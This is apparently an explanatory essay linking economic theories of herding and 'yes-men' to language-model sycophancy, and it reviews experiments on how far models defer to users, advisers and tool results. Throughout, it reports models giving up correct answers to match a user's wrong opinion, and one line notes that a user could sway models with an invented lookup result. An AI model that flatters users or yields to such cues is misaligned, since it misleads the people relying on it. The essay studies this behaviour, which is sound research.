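Copying does better in the middle column mostly because it makes failure less damaging to Ben's reputation. If Ann and Ben are both wrong, they may still be able managers who were misled by the same evidence. Ben looks much worse if he alone is wrong, because two able managers would never have disagreed. Moreno de Barreda (2011) derives the result in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* and describes this effect as sharing the blame.

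Once the market expects Ben to copy, his choice reveals nothing about him. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, write that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability. If more managers choose after Ben, they all copy Ann, so their readings never become public.

This can lose money that rational herding would have saved. Suppose the project gains $1 million if it succeeds and loses $2 million if it fails. Ann's favorable reading puts the chance of success at 70 percent, for an average gain of $100,000, so she invests. Ben's unfavorable reading cancels hers and puts the chance back at 50 percent. A manager who cared about the money would now decline, but Ben invests anyway, at an average loss of $500,000.

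Scharfstein and Stein thought that this result required able managers' errors to be correlated. In the last column of the table, where the errors are independent, Ben can expect the same reputation whether or not he copies Ann. In a 2000 comment on Scharfstein and Stein, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this equality depends on the project starting with even odds. If the project starts with a 55 percent chance of success and Ann invests, Ben's contrary reading brings the chance back to 55 percent. He can then expect a reputation of 43 percent if he copies her and 38 percent if he doesn't, even though their errors are independent.

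Correlation still makes the herding stronger. With independent errors and 55 percent odds, Ben ignores his reading only if Ann makes the choice the odds already favored. If able managers always get the same reading, he copies her whichever choice she makes. Correlation can also determine whether managers herd when they have a fairly good idea of their own ability, since without it they may be willing to choose differently from others. The same comment describes how concern for reputation can also lead some managers with poor prospects to contradict their predecessors when they should have followed them.

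Data from financial markets fit parts of this theory but cannot separate it from other explanations. Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, found that mutual funds that followed the institutional crowd earned over 2 percent less a year than funds that went against it. Rational herding would also lead less skilled managers to copy more, because their own evidence is weaker. This performance gap was larger among managers with stronger career concerns, which points toward reputation. But fund managers may also buy the same shares because they have all seen the same news, and Bikhchandani and Sharma note that researchers can rarely tell the motive behind a trade from records of holdings and prices.

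### Paying people to match the boss

Sometimes agreement earns a reward directly, without changing anyone's view of the worker's ability. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers firms that have no objective measure of a worker's performance and rely on a supervisor's judgment. Rewarding effort on the basis of that judgment gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

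Suppose a supervisor labels a sample of posts and pays moderators a bonus for each label that matches. The supervisor is right 80 percent of the time. A careful moderator is right 90 percent of the time and, if the two make their mistakes independently, matches the supervisor on 74 percent of posts. A moderator who guesses matches on half. The bonus therefore rewards careful work even though nobody knows the correct labels. But a moderator who finds out what the supervisor thinks can match every time without reading the posts. A partial hint also helps, and the moderator will sometimes follow it even when her own reading of the post is better.

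Unlike the managers, the moderator only needs to match, not to look competent. A later review that proved her right wouldn't help her unless it also changed the bonus.

Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest. He also expects the problem to lead to more centralized decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that this trade-off is avoidable, because a well-designed contract can make a worker both put in the effort and report truthfully. On their account, subjective evaluation produces yes-men only when contracts are crude.

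### How far this describes preference training

In preference training, the rater corresponds to the evaluator, the rater's existing belief to the supervisor's 80 percent, and the reward to the advisor's reputation. A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is correct may reward it for fitting what they already believe. Looking up the facts or automatically testing whether a computer program works has the same effect as the expert panel. The theory therefore suggests that training rewards agreement most on questions where raters hold firm opinions and cannot easily check the answer. How much raters actually reward agreement has to be measured.

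The rater's task is closer to Prendergast's bonus than to the labor market's judgment of a manager, because a rater scores a particular answer and need not form any view of how able the model is. Raters also often compare two answers instead of scoring one, but this competition may not remove the incentive to conform. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts who care about their standing relative to others face essentially the same incentives as a single expert, provided their evidence is independent. Two answers from the same language model probably don't meet that condition, so the result is only a rough guide here.

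A larger difference is that the evaluators in these theories understand the advisor's incentives, so a supervisor who notices constant agreement stops giving credit for it. A reward model doesn't make this correction by itself. If developers fit it once to raters' choices and leave it unchanged, it will reward the thousandth agreeable answer as much as the first. The pressure to agree could then last longer than it would with a rational supervisor. However, developers choose what to reward, whereas a manager's employer cannot change how the labor market judges managers. Developers could reward accuracy where they can check it, or collect the raters' own answers separately.

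Training can also make a language model more agreeable even if the model has none of a manager's motives and no information about who the rater is. In that case, the economic theory may explain why training favored agreement without describing what happens inside the model when it answers.

### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter can change one circumstance at a time and ask a language model the same question again, a kind of test that Bikhchandani and Sharma could not run with market data. The table shows what the simplest forms of rational herding, reputational herding and anchoring each predict. These predictions apply when the model knows about each change and the evaluator shares the opinion in the prompt.

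| What the experimenter changes | Rational herding | Reputational herding | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's accuracy | The model defers more to a more accurate source. | Accuracy matters only if it affects the evaluator's confidence in the opinion. | Accuracy makes little difference. |
| Who sees the answer | Deference stays the same. | The model defers more when an evaluator who holds the opinion will see the answer, and less when the reader has no opinion or nobody is judging. | Deference stays the same. |
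| Whether the evaluator will learn the truth | Deference stays the same. | Deference usually falls toward the level that the evidence justifies, though shared errors can keep it higher. | Deference stays the same. |
| Whether the opinion is informative | The model ignores an opinion that it knows to be random. | The model still defers if the evaluator believes the opinion. | The model still moves toward the opinion. |

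No single row separates all three explanations. Suppose the model knows that someone chose a label by tossing a coin, but the supervisor takes it seriously. If the model moves toward the label, rational herding cannot be the reason, but reputational herding and anchoring both remain possible. The experimenter could then tell the model that only a computer program with no opinion will read its answer. A fall in deference would favor reputational herding, while no change would fit anchoring.

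Deference that stays the same when the audience changes would also fit a trained habit of agreeing, which may persist when no rater is watching. Experiments that vary the audience can therefore detect deference that depends on who is watching, but they cannot rule out that the model learned to defer because doing so pleased raters. To investigate that, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model from before and after preference training, or train copies of it with different rewards.

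## Laboratory experiments with signals of known accuracy

A source's accuracy is the easiest of these circumstances to control, because an experimenter can create the evidence. Economists usually do this with two urns, one holding two red balls and a blue one, and the other holding two blue balls and a red one. The experimenter picks an urn at random. The players then take turns to draw a ball from it, look at the ball in private, put it back and announce to everyone which urn they think it came from. A red ball is twice as likely to come from the mostly red urn, so it provides exactly 1 bit of evidence, and all the players know this.

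If a player with a blue ball says "red" after two others have said "red", the experimenter can calculate whether the evidence justified it. That calculation isn't possible when a model follows a moderator's label on a real post, because nobody knows exactly how accurate the label or the model's own reading is. The game is also easy to run with language models, using a prompt that describes the private signal, gives its accuracy and lists what others chose.

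### Do people follow too little or too much?

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid people for correctly guessing which urn was being used. Rational cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses favored one urn, much as the theory predicts.

It is harder to tell whether people follow others as readily as they should, because real players make mistakes, so their guesses are worth less than the theory assumes. To account for this, Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments and estimated how often contradicting the private signal would have been correct for each combination of signal and earlier guesses. When contradicting it was more likely to be correct, players did so less than half the time. The average player contradicted her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to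 1 (one bit in log-odds), although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

Some of this reluctance was a statistical artifact. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012), a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, points out that he estimated the signals' accuracy from the recorded draws, although the players knew the true accuracy. In the comment's simulations, his method wrongly detected reluctance in players whose beliefs were correct but whose choices were noisy.

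They then used the true accuracies and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. The average player went against her own signal once the chance that it was wrong reached 61 percent, whereas Weizsäcker had found 68 percent. People followed others 60 percent of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44 percent in his results. Participants' mistakes were also fairly cheap, since they earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signals.

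So people seem slightly too reluctant to defer when their signals are about as good as everyone else's. When their own signals are better, they defer too much. In *Fragility of Information Cascades*, Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) had lines of nine students guess in turn, each with a signal that was right two times in three. Other students watched the guesses and had signals that were right four times in five, which is worth 2 bits of evidence. A rational cascade in the first group never contains enough evidence to outweigh 2 bits, so the better-informed students should have broken every cascade that contradicted their signals, but they broke fewer than 35 percent.

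The less-informed students were also more likely to follow longer herds. About two-thirds followed after two identical guesses, and almost all did after more than four, although in theory the later guesses add no information. Koessler and colleagues suggest that players allow for mistakes in earlier decisions. This is partly reasonable, because if people sometimes stick to their own signals when they should join a herd, each person who joins provides a little information.

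In the experiments reported in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), a herd of any length carried at most as much information as two private signals, or 2 bits. Some players had signals that were right 86 percent of the time, worth 2.6 bits, and should never have followed the herd. On average, they did follow it once the guesses that contradicted their signals outnumbered those that agreed by at least four. They would have earned more if they had seen nobody else's guesses. Players with signals that were right only 57 percent of the time made the opposite mistake and clung to them, so both groups adjusted too little for the quality of their own evidence.

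March and Ziegelmeyer then removed the social part of the game by showing players other people's signals instead of their guesses. Players with strong signals still gave them up too easily, even though there were no guesses to interpret or agree with. They gave them up even more easily when they watched computer players they knew were rational. Players relied too much on weak signals mainly when the other players were human, because they wrongly expected humans to pay little attention to their own signals.

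People who seem stubborn in following their own signals may be trying to help later players by giving them more information. In *Altruistic Observational Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2016), people whose choices were visible to later players contradicted their own signals less often than people whose choices stayed hidden, at least when herding paid only moderately well. Social learning can also do harm. In a game reported in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), where four people moved at a time, participants would have done much better on average by ignoring everyone else.

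### Nine models as clinicians, lawyers and investors

Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, adapted the urn game into three professional scenarios and tested nine language models on them, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In the medical scenario, the model plays a clinician choosing between appendicitis and diverticulitis, which are equally likely. The prompt gives it one symptom, which points to the right disease 66.7 percent of the time, and the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, labeled as humans or AIs, who are each also right 66.7 percent of the time.

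In the legal story, the model chooses between acquittal and conviction, and the clue and the advisers are each right 55 percent of the time. In the investment story, it decides whether a startup suits venture capital or a conservative investment, and the clue and the advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. Each model worked through 52 versions of each story three times. It reasoned step by step, chose an answer and stated its confidence.

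Zhong and colleagues then estimated how heavily the models weighted each source, using a regression of this form:

log-odds of the model's answer = constant + (private weight × private evidence) + (human weight × human advisers' evidence) + (AI weight × AI advisers' evidence)

The evidence is measured in log-odds, so following Bayes' rule means giving every source a weight of 1. Suppose the symptom suggests appendicitis and two human clinicians say diverticulitis. Under Bayes' rule, there is 1 bit of evidence for appendicitis and 2 bits for diverticulitis, which makes diverticulitis 67 percent likely. The models' weights in this story were 0.57 for the symptom and 0.66 for each clinician, which make diverticulitis 63 percent likely.

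The table shows all the weights. The last two columns convert them into the accuracy a Bayesian would have to assume to give a single clue or adviser that much weight.

| Story | Stated accuracy | Weight on private clue | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers | Implied accuracy of clue | Implied accuracy of adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 54% | 58% |
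| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 67% | 65% |

The models gave human and AI advisers almost the same weight in every story. In the medical and investment stories, they underweighted all the information. In the legal story, they overweighted the advisers, giving them nearly twice the weight of an equally accurate private clue.

A weight of 1.55 reflects only a small difference in stated confidence, because the evidence it multiplies is so weak. Near even odds, saying 60 percent instead of 55 doubles the weight. When the evidence in the legal story justified 55, 60 or 65 percent confidence, the models that chose the likelier verdict averaged 57, 61 and 68 percent. They were further off in the investment story, where they averaged 63 percent when the evidence justified 70.

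The overweighting rarely led to worse choices either. The models picked the likelier verdict 94 percent of the time when the evidence favored it by one signal, and every time when the margin was two or three. The overweighting had more effect on ties, where the advisers exactly cancelled the private clue. The models followed their own clue in 40 percent of ties in the legal story, 54 percent in the medical one and 61 percent in the investment one. Neither choice is a mistake in a tie, but following the advisers gives later observers less information, as it did in the moderators' queue.

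This analysis takes 1 as the correct weight, which assumes that the advisers judged independently. The experiment therefore tests how models combine independent opinions, but not whether they detect that the later choices in a cascade are uninformative.

### Is overweighting a sign of social pressure?

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat others' opinions as evidence, from normative influence, where they conform to win approval. Reputational herding is closer to normative influence. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models mostly respond to information, but that high uncertainty adds a "normative-like" pull toward the group.

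The experiment can't show that uncertainty was responsible, because each level of accuracy came with its own story. The models may have given the clue little weight because it was circumstantial evidence, or treated the legal experts as more accurate than the stated figure, which was barely better than a coin toss. The other two stories suggest that wording matters. Their accuracies are close, at 66.7 and 70 percent, yet the models gave the advisers more weight than the clue in one and less in the other. A difference of about three percentage points is unlikely to have caused that reversal. An experimenter would need to run every story at every level of accuracy to separate the effect of wording from that of accuracy.

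The word "normative" is a further stretch. Nothing in the design varied who would approve of the answer or whether agreement earned a reward. A model that simply overestimated the advisers' accuracy would produce the same weights. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) observes that language models don't feel approval or embarrassment as people do, so their conformity must come from learned habits, the aim of following instructions or an implicit estimate of reliability. Zhong and colleagues themselves consider that the models may only be reproducing patterns in human text, and they take the equal treatment of human and AI advisers as support for this. (*Who Do LLMs Trust?* found that human experts swayed models more than other models did, so the equal treatment may not hold in other settings.)

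Experiments with people suggest how to test the normative reading. March and Ziegelmeyer's players followed the majority too much even when they saw only the majority's signals. An experimenter could likewise replace the legal advisers with further clues of 55 percent accuracy. If a model also gave those clues a weight of 1.55, social influence would not be needed to explain the weight it gave the advisers. An experimenter could also reward agreement directly, as Hung and Plott (2001) did in *Information Cascades* by adding a payment for conformity to the urn game. If a model gave the advisers more weight when told that its score depended on matching the panel, that would be much better evidence of a pull toward approval.

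### A market where following the crowd has a price

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) used four AI models to repeat a trading experiment from *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2009). The original traders were 32 professionals in London, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The share they traded was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader could see the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time. Traders took turns to buy one share, sell one or do nothing. Buyers earned the share's value minus the price, and sellers earned the price minus the value.

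The price changes what a rational trader should do. Suppose the first two traders follow their signals and buy. There is then an 84 percent chance that the share is worth 100, so the market maker, played by a computer, raises the price to 84. A third trader with a bad signal should value the share at 70, because her signal cancels one of the other two. She would join the majority in the moderators' queue, since 70 percent is still better than even, but in the market she should sell because the share costs 84. With a good signal she should value it at 93 and buy. The price already includes the information in earlier trades, so a trader can profit only from her own signal, and no rational cascade can start.

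In a second version of the market, the market maker sets the price as if there were only a 15 percent chance that anything had happened to affect the share's value, so the price responds slowly to trades. Anyone who receives a signal knows that something has happened, so she can learn more from the earlier trades than the price reflects, and following them can be profitable. Hansen and Lee ran a third version in which the price stayed at 50. This version is essentially the moderators' queue with money at stake, and following is profitable once one side is ahead by two trades.

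In all three versions, traders state what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one before they learn which they have, so a cascade can be observed directly when a trader chooses the same trade for both. The table compares the professionals with the average of the four models in the first two versions, using figures from a later presentation by Hansen and Lee (2026), also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

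| Decision | Professionals, full price adjustment | Models, full price adjustment | Professionals, slow price adjustment | Models, slow price adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal and do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
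| Trade against both signals | 3% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee's label "rational" for the decisions in the first row is accurate only when the price adjusts fully. In that case, following the signal is always best, and the models on average did better than the professionals. Individual models varied widely, from 98 percent for Llama 3 to 37 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When the price adjusted slowly, herding would have been the best choice in 37 percent of the models' decisions, but the models never herded. The professionals herded in only about a tenth of the cases where it was their best choice. With a fixed price, the models followed their own signals more than 99 percent of the time, although herding would have been the best choice in about a third of decisions.

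### Why the models ignored the other traders

The models' written explanations suggest a reason. In one round with slow price adjustment, four traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the share was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. Those values use only the private signal. With the earlier trades included, the share was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so the model should have bought either way.

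The same shortcut explains the few cascades that did occur, all of which went against the crowd. In one round with full price adjustment, a run of sales had pushed the price down to about 16. Two model traders chose to buy whichever signal they received, because they calculated that the share was worth 30 even after a bad signal. The share was actually worth about 7 after a bad signal once the earlier sales were included.

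Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify the models' written explanations. In the version with slow price adjustment, the models calculated the share's value from their signal alone in 63 percent of explanations. Each Claude model did so in 99 percent of its explanations, but Llama 3 did so in only 4 percent. Llama 3 referred to market trends in almost a third of its explanations and still followed its own signal every time, so leaving the trades out of the calculation can't fully explain its behavior. The explanations may also not show what determined the models' answers.

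Hansen and Lee told models to act as rational agents who use all available information to maximize their payoff, and found behavior similar to the original. Changing the exchange rate so that winnings were worthless, or worth a million pounds per unit, also had little effect.

The models' behavior changed when Hansen and Lee guided them toward profit-maximizing decisions, but the prompt told them when herding was optimal, which they had failed to work out for themselves. With slow price adjustment, the guided models herded in 47 percent of decisions, although herding was now optimal in 82 percent. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units. The models had not understood what other people's trades revealed, and telling them when to herd only partly made up for this.

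In another variation, some models responded to a signal's color as well as the probability it conveyed. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee made red good and green bad, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell to 51 percent with slow price adjustment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its signals every time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If a color can reverse a model's decisions, a model might also rely more or less on a clue depending on whether it is a patient's symptom or a piece of circumstantial evidence.

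### Why the two studies disagree

Zhong and colleagues found that models gave other people's opinions considerable weight, sometimes too much. Hansen and Lee found that models almost ignored other people's choices. The price mechanism can't fully explain this disagreement, because it remains when the price is fixed.

The investment story and the fixed-price market pose nearly the same problem. In both, signals are right 70 percent of the time, and a rational player should side with two others against a single private signal. With the weights Zhong and colleagues estimated, two advisers count for 1.42 and the private signal for 0.85, so a typical model would follow the advisers. In Hansen and Lee's market, models had equally good reasons to follow others but almost never did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part in both experiments, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference either.

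The most likely reason is that the two studies presented the evidence differently. Zhong and colleagues' prompts presented each opinion as advice and stated the adviser's accuracy, so a model only had to combine the numbers it was given. Hansen and Lee's prompts listed trades such as "buy, buy, sell", and the model had to infer that each trade probably reflected a signal that was right 70 percent of the time. Each new prompt also included the model's earlier reasoning, so a model that left the trades out of one calculation could easily do so again. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a sentence to the trading prompt about what each trade reveals, without saying when to herd.

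Other experiments also find that models give too little weight to group behavior. In *Bridging Expectation Signals* (Wang and Liu, 2026), models playing households and company executives gave much more weight to individual signals than to aggregate ones. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models repeat an experiment in which uninformed customers must judge a product partly by the wait that earlier customers create. No model reproduced all the human results, perhaps partly because the simulated customers never produced informative waiting times, leaving the uninformed ones little to learn from.

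### What newer models might change

Hansen and Lee's 2026 version reports results for the same four models, the newest of which, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025. The closest evidence on current models comes from general tests of how well they combine information. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first, but with reasoning they produced nearly exact probabilities and stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence. Models that reason first would probably make much smaller errors in Zhong and colleagues' stories, where the prompt gives the accuracies.

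Models perform less reliably in other tests. *BayesBench* (2026) adapted a classic relative of the urn game for seven open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) and found that larger models could become too certain in a coin task. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models could update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but did so less well as a game went on.

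Claude 3.7 Sonnet left other people's choices out of its calculation even with extended reasoning switched on, and better arithmetic might not help a model that does this. Models are not immune to herding, although there was almost no herding in Hansen and Lee's market. Every model tested in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), where populations of models generate their own public signal, herded.

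### When nobody states the accuracy

These games give the model each source's accuracy, but a model judging a real post has to estimate it. Errors in that estimate can matter more than the weighting errors the games measure. Suppose a model gives every source a weight of 1 but believes that a moderator who is right 70 percent of the time is right 90 percent of the time. It will treat the moderator's label as 3.2 bits of evidence instead of 1.2 and defer far too much. Even a model that underweights advice in the games could defer too much on real posts if it overestimated people's accuracy by enough. Low deference in a game is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a wrong label.

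In the games, the prompt includes the private signal and its accuracy, whereas a model reading a post must also judge how reliable its own interpretation is. The games also rule out correlated errors.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information by recording each person's judgment before showing them anyone else's. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), 538 people judged the credibility of news items in sequence. Each recorded an initial impression before seeing the earlier judgments, so the researchers could estimate how accurate people's private signals were.

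The same approach would work for a moderator and a language model, given a set of posts whose correct labels are known. The experimenter would collect the moderator's labels and the model's independent answers, then measure how often each is right and how often they make the same mistakes. The experimenter could use these figures to calculate how far an average label should move the model. The right amount for a particular post could be quite different, since a model may have good reason to be almost certain about an open threat and unsure about a sarcastic remark.

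## Experiments that vary who states the opinion and who sees the answer

Exam questions fall between the urn and the real post because the experimenter knows the right answer, but a model has to estimate how reliable its own knowledge is. Shapira and colleagues used such questions in experiments that varied who stated an opinion and who would read the reply, while keeping the opinion the same.

The researchers tested four commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic fields. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly on its own, then asked those questions again with an added sentence endorsing a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated highest, because a random one might have been too implausible to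 sway the models. They then measured how often each model gave up its correct answer for the endorsed one.

### The same claim from different sources

In the simplest version, the user writes "I believe the answer is" and names the wrong option. Other versions attribute the same option to a friend, a professor, a standard textbook or several independent experts. In another, the model calls a lookup tool that returns the wrong answer.

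The models followed all of these sources some of the time, and they followed the credible ones far more often than the user. Shapira and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user and another source each endorsed a different wrong option. Models that changed their answer sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy. If the changes came mainly from a tendency to please the user, the models should have sided with the user more often.

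The lookup tool was especially persuasive. However, most models moved nearly as far when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer, so attributing the answer to a lookup mattered more than how the result arrived. A user could presumably exploit this by inventing a lookup result.

Smaller models also give less weight to what users say. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models a passage that supported the correct answer to a question they had got wrong. When the prompt called the passage a reference note, the models corrected their answers in 54 to 64 percent of cases on average. When the user presented the same text as a personal opinion, they did so in 40 to 56 percent.

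Models seem much worse at distinguishing between users with different stated expertise. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a user's unsupported opinion led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 64 percent of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed this rate by less than five percentage points in every model. Ignoring these descriptions could be sensible because anyone can claim to be an expert, but that wouldn't justify agreeing so often with a self-described beginner.

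### Does deference rise by the right amount?

In another version, the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 20, 50 or 90 percent. Models adopted the source's answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. This favors rational herding over anchoring, because under anchoring the stated accuracy should make little difference.

It is harder to say whether the models moved by the right amount. Suppose a question has ten options and a source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. A source that is right 20 percent of the time names a given option 20 percent of the time when that option is correct, and about 9 percent of the time when that option is wrong. Its endorsement therefore provides 1.2 bits of evidence for the option, even though the source is usually wrong. An endorsement provides 3.2 bits if the source is 50 percent accurate, and 6.3 bits if it is 90 percent accurate.

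If a model gives its own answer an 80 percent chance and the endorsed option 10 percent, it favors its own answer by 3 bits. It should ignore the weakest source, follow the middle one by a narrow margin, and follow the best one with little doubt.

If the wrong option is tempting enough to attract half of each source's mistakes, the endorsements are instead worth −1, 1 and 4.2 bits. The weakest source's endorsement then counts against the option, and only the best source's endorsement justifies a switch. Shapira and colleagues deliberately chose tempting options, so this calculation may be closer to their experiment.

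They don't compute a benchmark of this kind because it requires the model's initial confidence and the source's true informativeness, which are usually unknown. Their result shows that deference moves in the right direction, but it could still be much too strong at every level of accuracy. Anchoring could also explain some of the deference, and experiments with uninformative scores detect it better.

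### When only a grader sees the answer

A user who states an opinion and also sees the answer could influence a model in two ways. The model might treat the opinion as weak evidence, and it might also favor a reply the user will like. To separate these effects, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one version that the user would see the answer and could respond. In the other version, they said that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user would never find out what it was. In both versions, they told the models that the answer would be scored only on whether it was correct.

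The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both versions.

This would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so Shapira and colleagues checked that in two ways. They asked the models who would receive the answer and what determined the score. They also added a game in which one choice earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while the other earned 0.4 points regardless. To maximize its score, a model should make the first choice when the user receives the response and the second when only the grader does. In other rounds, the second choice was always better, to test whether a model simply made the first choice whenever a user would see the response. These checks confirmed that the models could identify who would receive the answer and used that information when it affected their score.

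The result is evidence against the idea that models agree to please the user at the moment of answering. Of the three explanations in the earlier table of predictions, only reputational herding implied that the audience should matter.

It isn't a complete test of that explanation, though. In both versions, the model was told that its answer would be checked against the truth, and reputational herding usually weakens when the evaluator will learn the truth. Even a model that cared most about its score had no reason to agree with a wrong suggestion. A better test would add a third version in which the user alone scores the answer and never learns whether it was right. If deference rose in that version, the models would be responding to approval after all.

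The result also does not rule out that models learned in training to agree with users and still do so when no user is present.

### The extra pull of the user

Models follow credible sources more than they follow the user. But Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, such as a friend of the user.

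*BASIL* measures this difference on questions that often have no agreed answer, such as whether an action is morally acceptable or how a negotiation will end. Each model estimates a probability under three conditions: the prompt contains no opinion, it says that someone with a common first name believes the outcome will occur, or the user states that belief. The third-party condition controls for the information in an opinion. If the named person and the user are both unknown to the model and equally likely to be right, a rational model should shift its estimate equally for both.

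The table applies the average log-odds shifts in *BASIL* to a model that would have said 50 percent without any opinion.

| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

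The user had a statistically significant extra effect in all six models. In the two small Llama models, this effect accounted for all of the movement, which looks like fairly pure sycophancy. In the last three models, it added only about two points.

A model could defensibly give the user's opinion slightly more weight than Emily's, because the user has presumably read the question, while Emily's view is hearsay. But this can't plausibly explain why a model ignores Emily entirely and shifts 26 points toward the user's opinion.

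*BASIL* also tests whether the models follow Bayes' rule. Each model states how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely it would be otherwise. These three numbers determine what the model's estimate should be after it sees the evidence. A model that starts at 40 percent and rates the evidence as twice as likely if the outcome occurs should end at 57 percent. Before anyone had offered an opinion, the models' estimates typically missed the calculated figure by 20 to 45 percentage points.

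A user's support for an outcome usually made the model's error larger when its estimate was already too high and smaller when it was too low. This follows almost directly from the upward push of the user's support, which helps a low estimate unless it overshoots. A test of accuracy could therefore make sycophancy look useful in a model that reacts too weakly to evidence.

The calculated figure also gives the user's opinion no weight. If the opinion deserved some weight, *BASIL* would count part of a justified movement as error. The comparison with a third party is therefore the better guide to sycophancy, and it only partly supports the rational account. Four of the six models moved toward a stranger's opinion as well as the user's, as they should if they treat opinions as evidence. But the evidence doesn't justify all of the user's extra influence, and the models were already poor at Bayesian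 updating.

### Confidence that follows the user's

*Pander Score* covers newer models and measures the confidence expressed in ordinary replies, without asking for a probability. It uses 349 claims on a range of topics, with 32 prompts about each. Two AI judges estimate how confident each user and each reply sounds, and screen out prompts that contain new evidence. The score is the slope described earlier, multiplied by 100, so a score of 100 means the model's confidence moved as far as the user's on the log-odds scale.

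For example, replacing an undecided user with one who seems 90 percent sure raises the user's log-odds by 3.2 bits. A model with a score of 28 would move by 0.9 bits, enough to take it from 50 percent to 65 percent. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28, the highest among the current flagship models in conversation. Claude Fable 5 scored 1, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

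All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, and Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 16 to 65. At a score of 65, the more confident user would move the model from 50 percent to 81 percent. *Pander Score* gives the example of a doctor who says a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. A model can write the report and still point out that the symptoms suggest otherwise. The instructional score includes only prompts like this one, where accuracy seems to matter, and leaves out tasks such as writing one side of a school debate.

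Rational herding does not easily explain this increase. The doctor's opinion is equally good evidence whether she asks a question or requests a report, so it should affect the model's output equally. A more likely explanation is that models have learned to carry out instructions as given, and the finished text repeats the user's premise whether or not the model's conversational replies would agree with it. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because one of the two judges gave instructional scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other's.

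The conversational scores are easier to reconcile with rational updating. *Pander Score* uses claims on which the user probably has no information that the model lacks, so a rational model should score near zero, and some models do. A score of 28 suggests that a model gives too much weight to the user's conviction.

But a model that never changed its answers would also score zero, as *Pander Score* acknowledges. To find out whether a low score reflects good judgment or inflexibility, researchers have to give the same model a good reason to change its answer.

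### Less deference to everyone

Shapira and colleagues did this by changing the mix of questions. Half were still questions the model had answered correctly, paired with a wrong suggestion. The other half were questions it had answered incorrectly, paired with the correct answer. The suggestion came either from the user or from a source the prompt described as trustworthy.

Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions less often than Claude Sonnet 5, both from the user (21 percent of the time against 78 percent) and from the credible source (27 percent against 98 percent). Its lower rate with the user therefore may not mean that it is less sycophantic.

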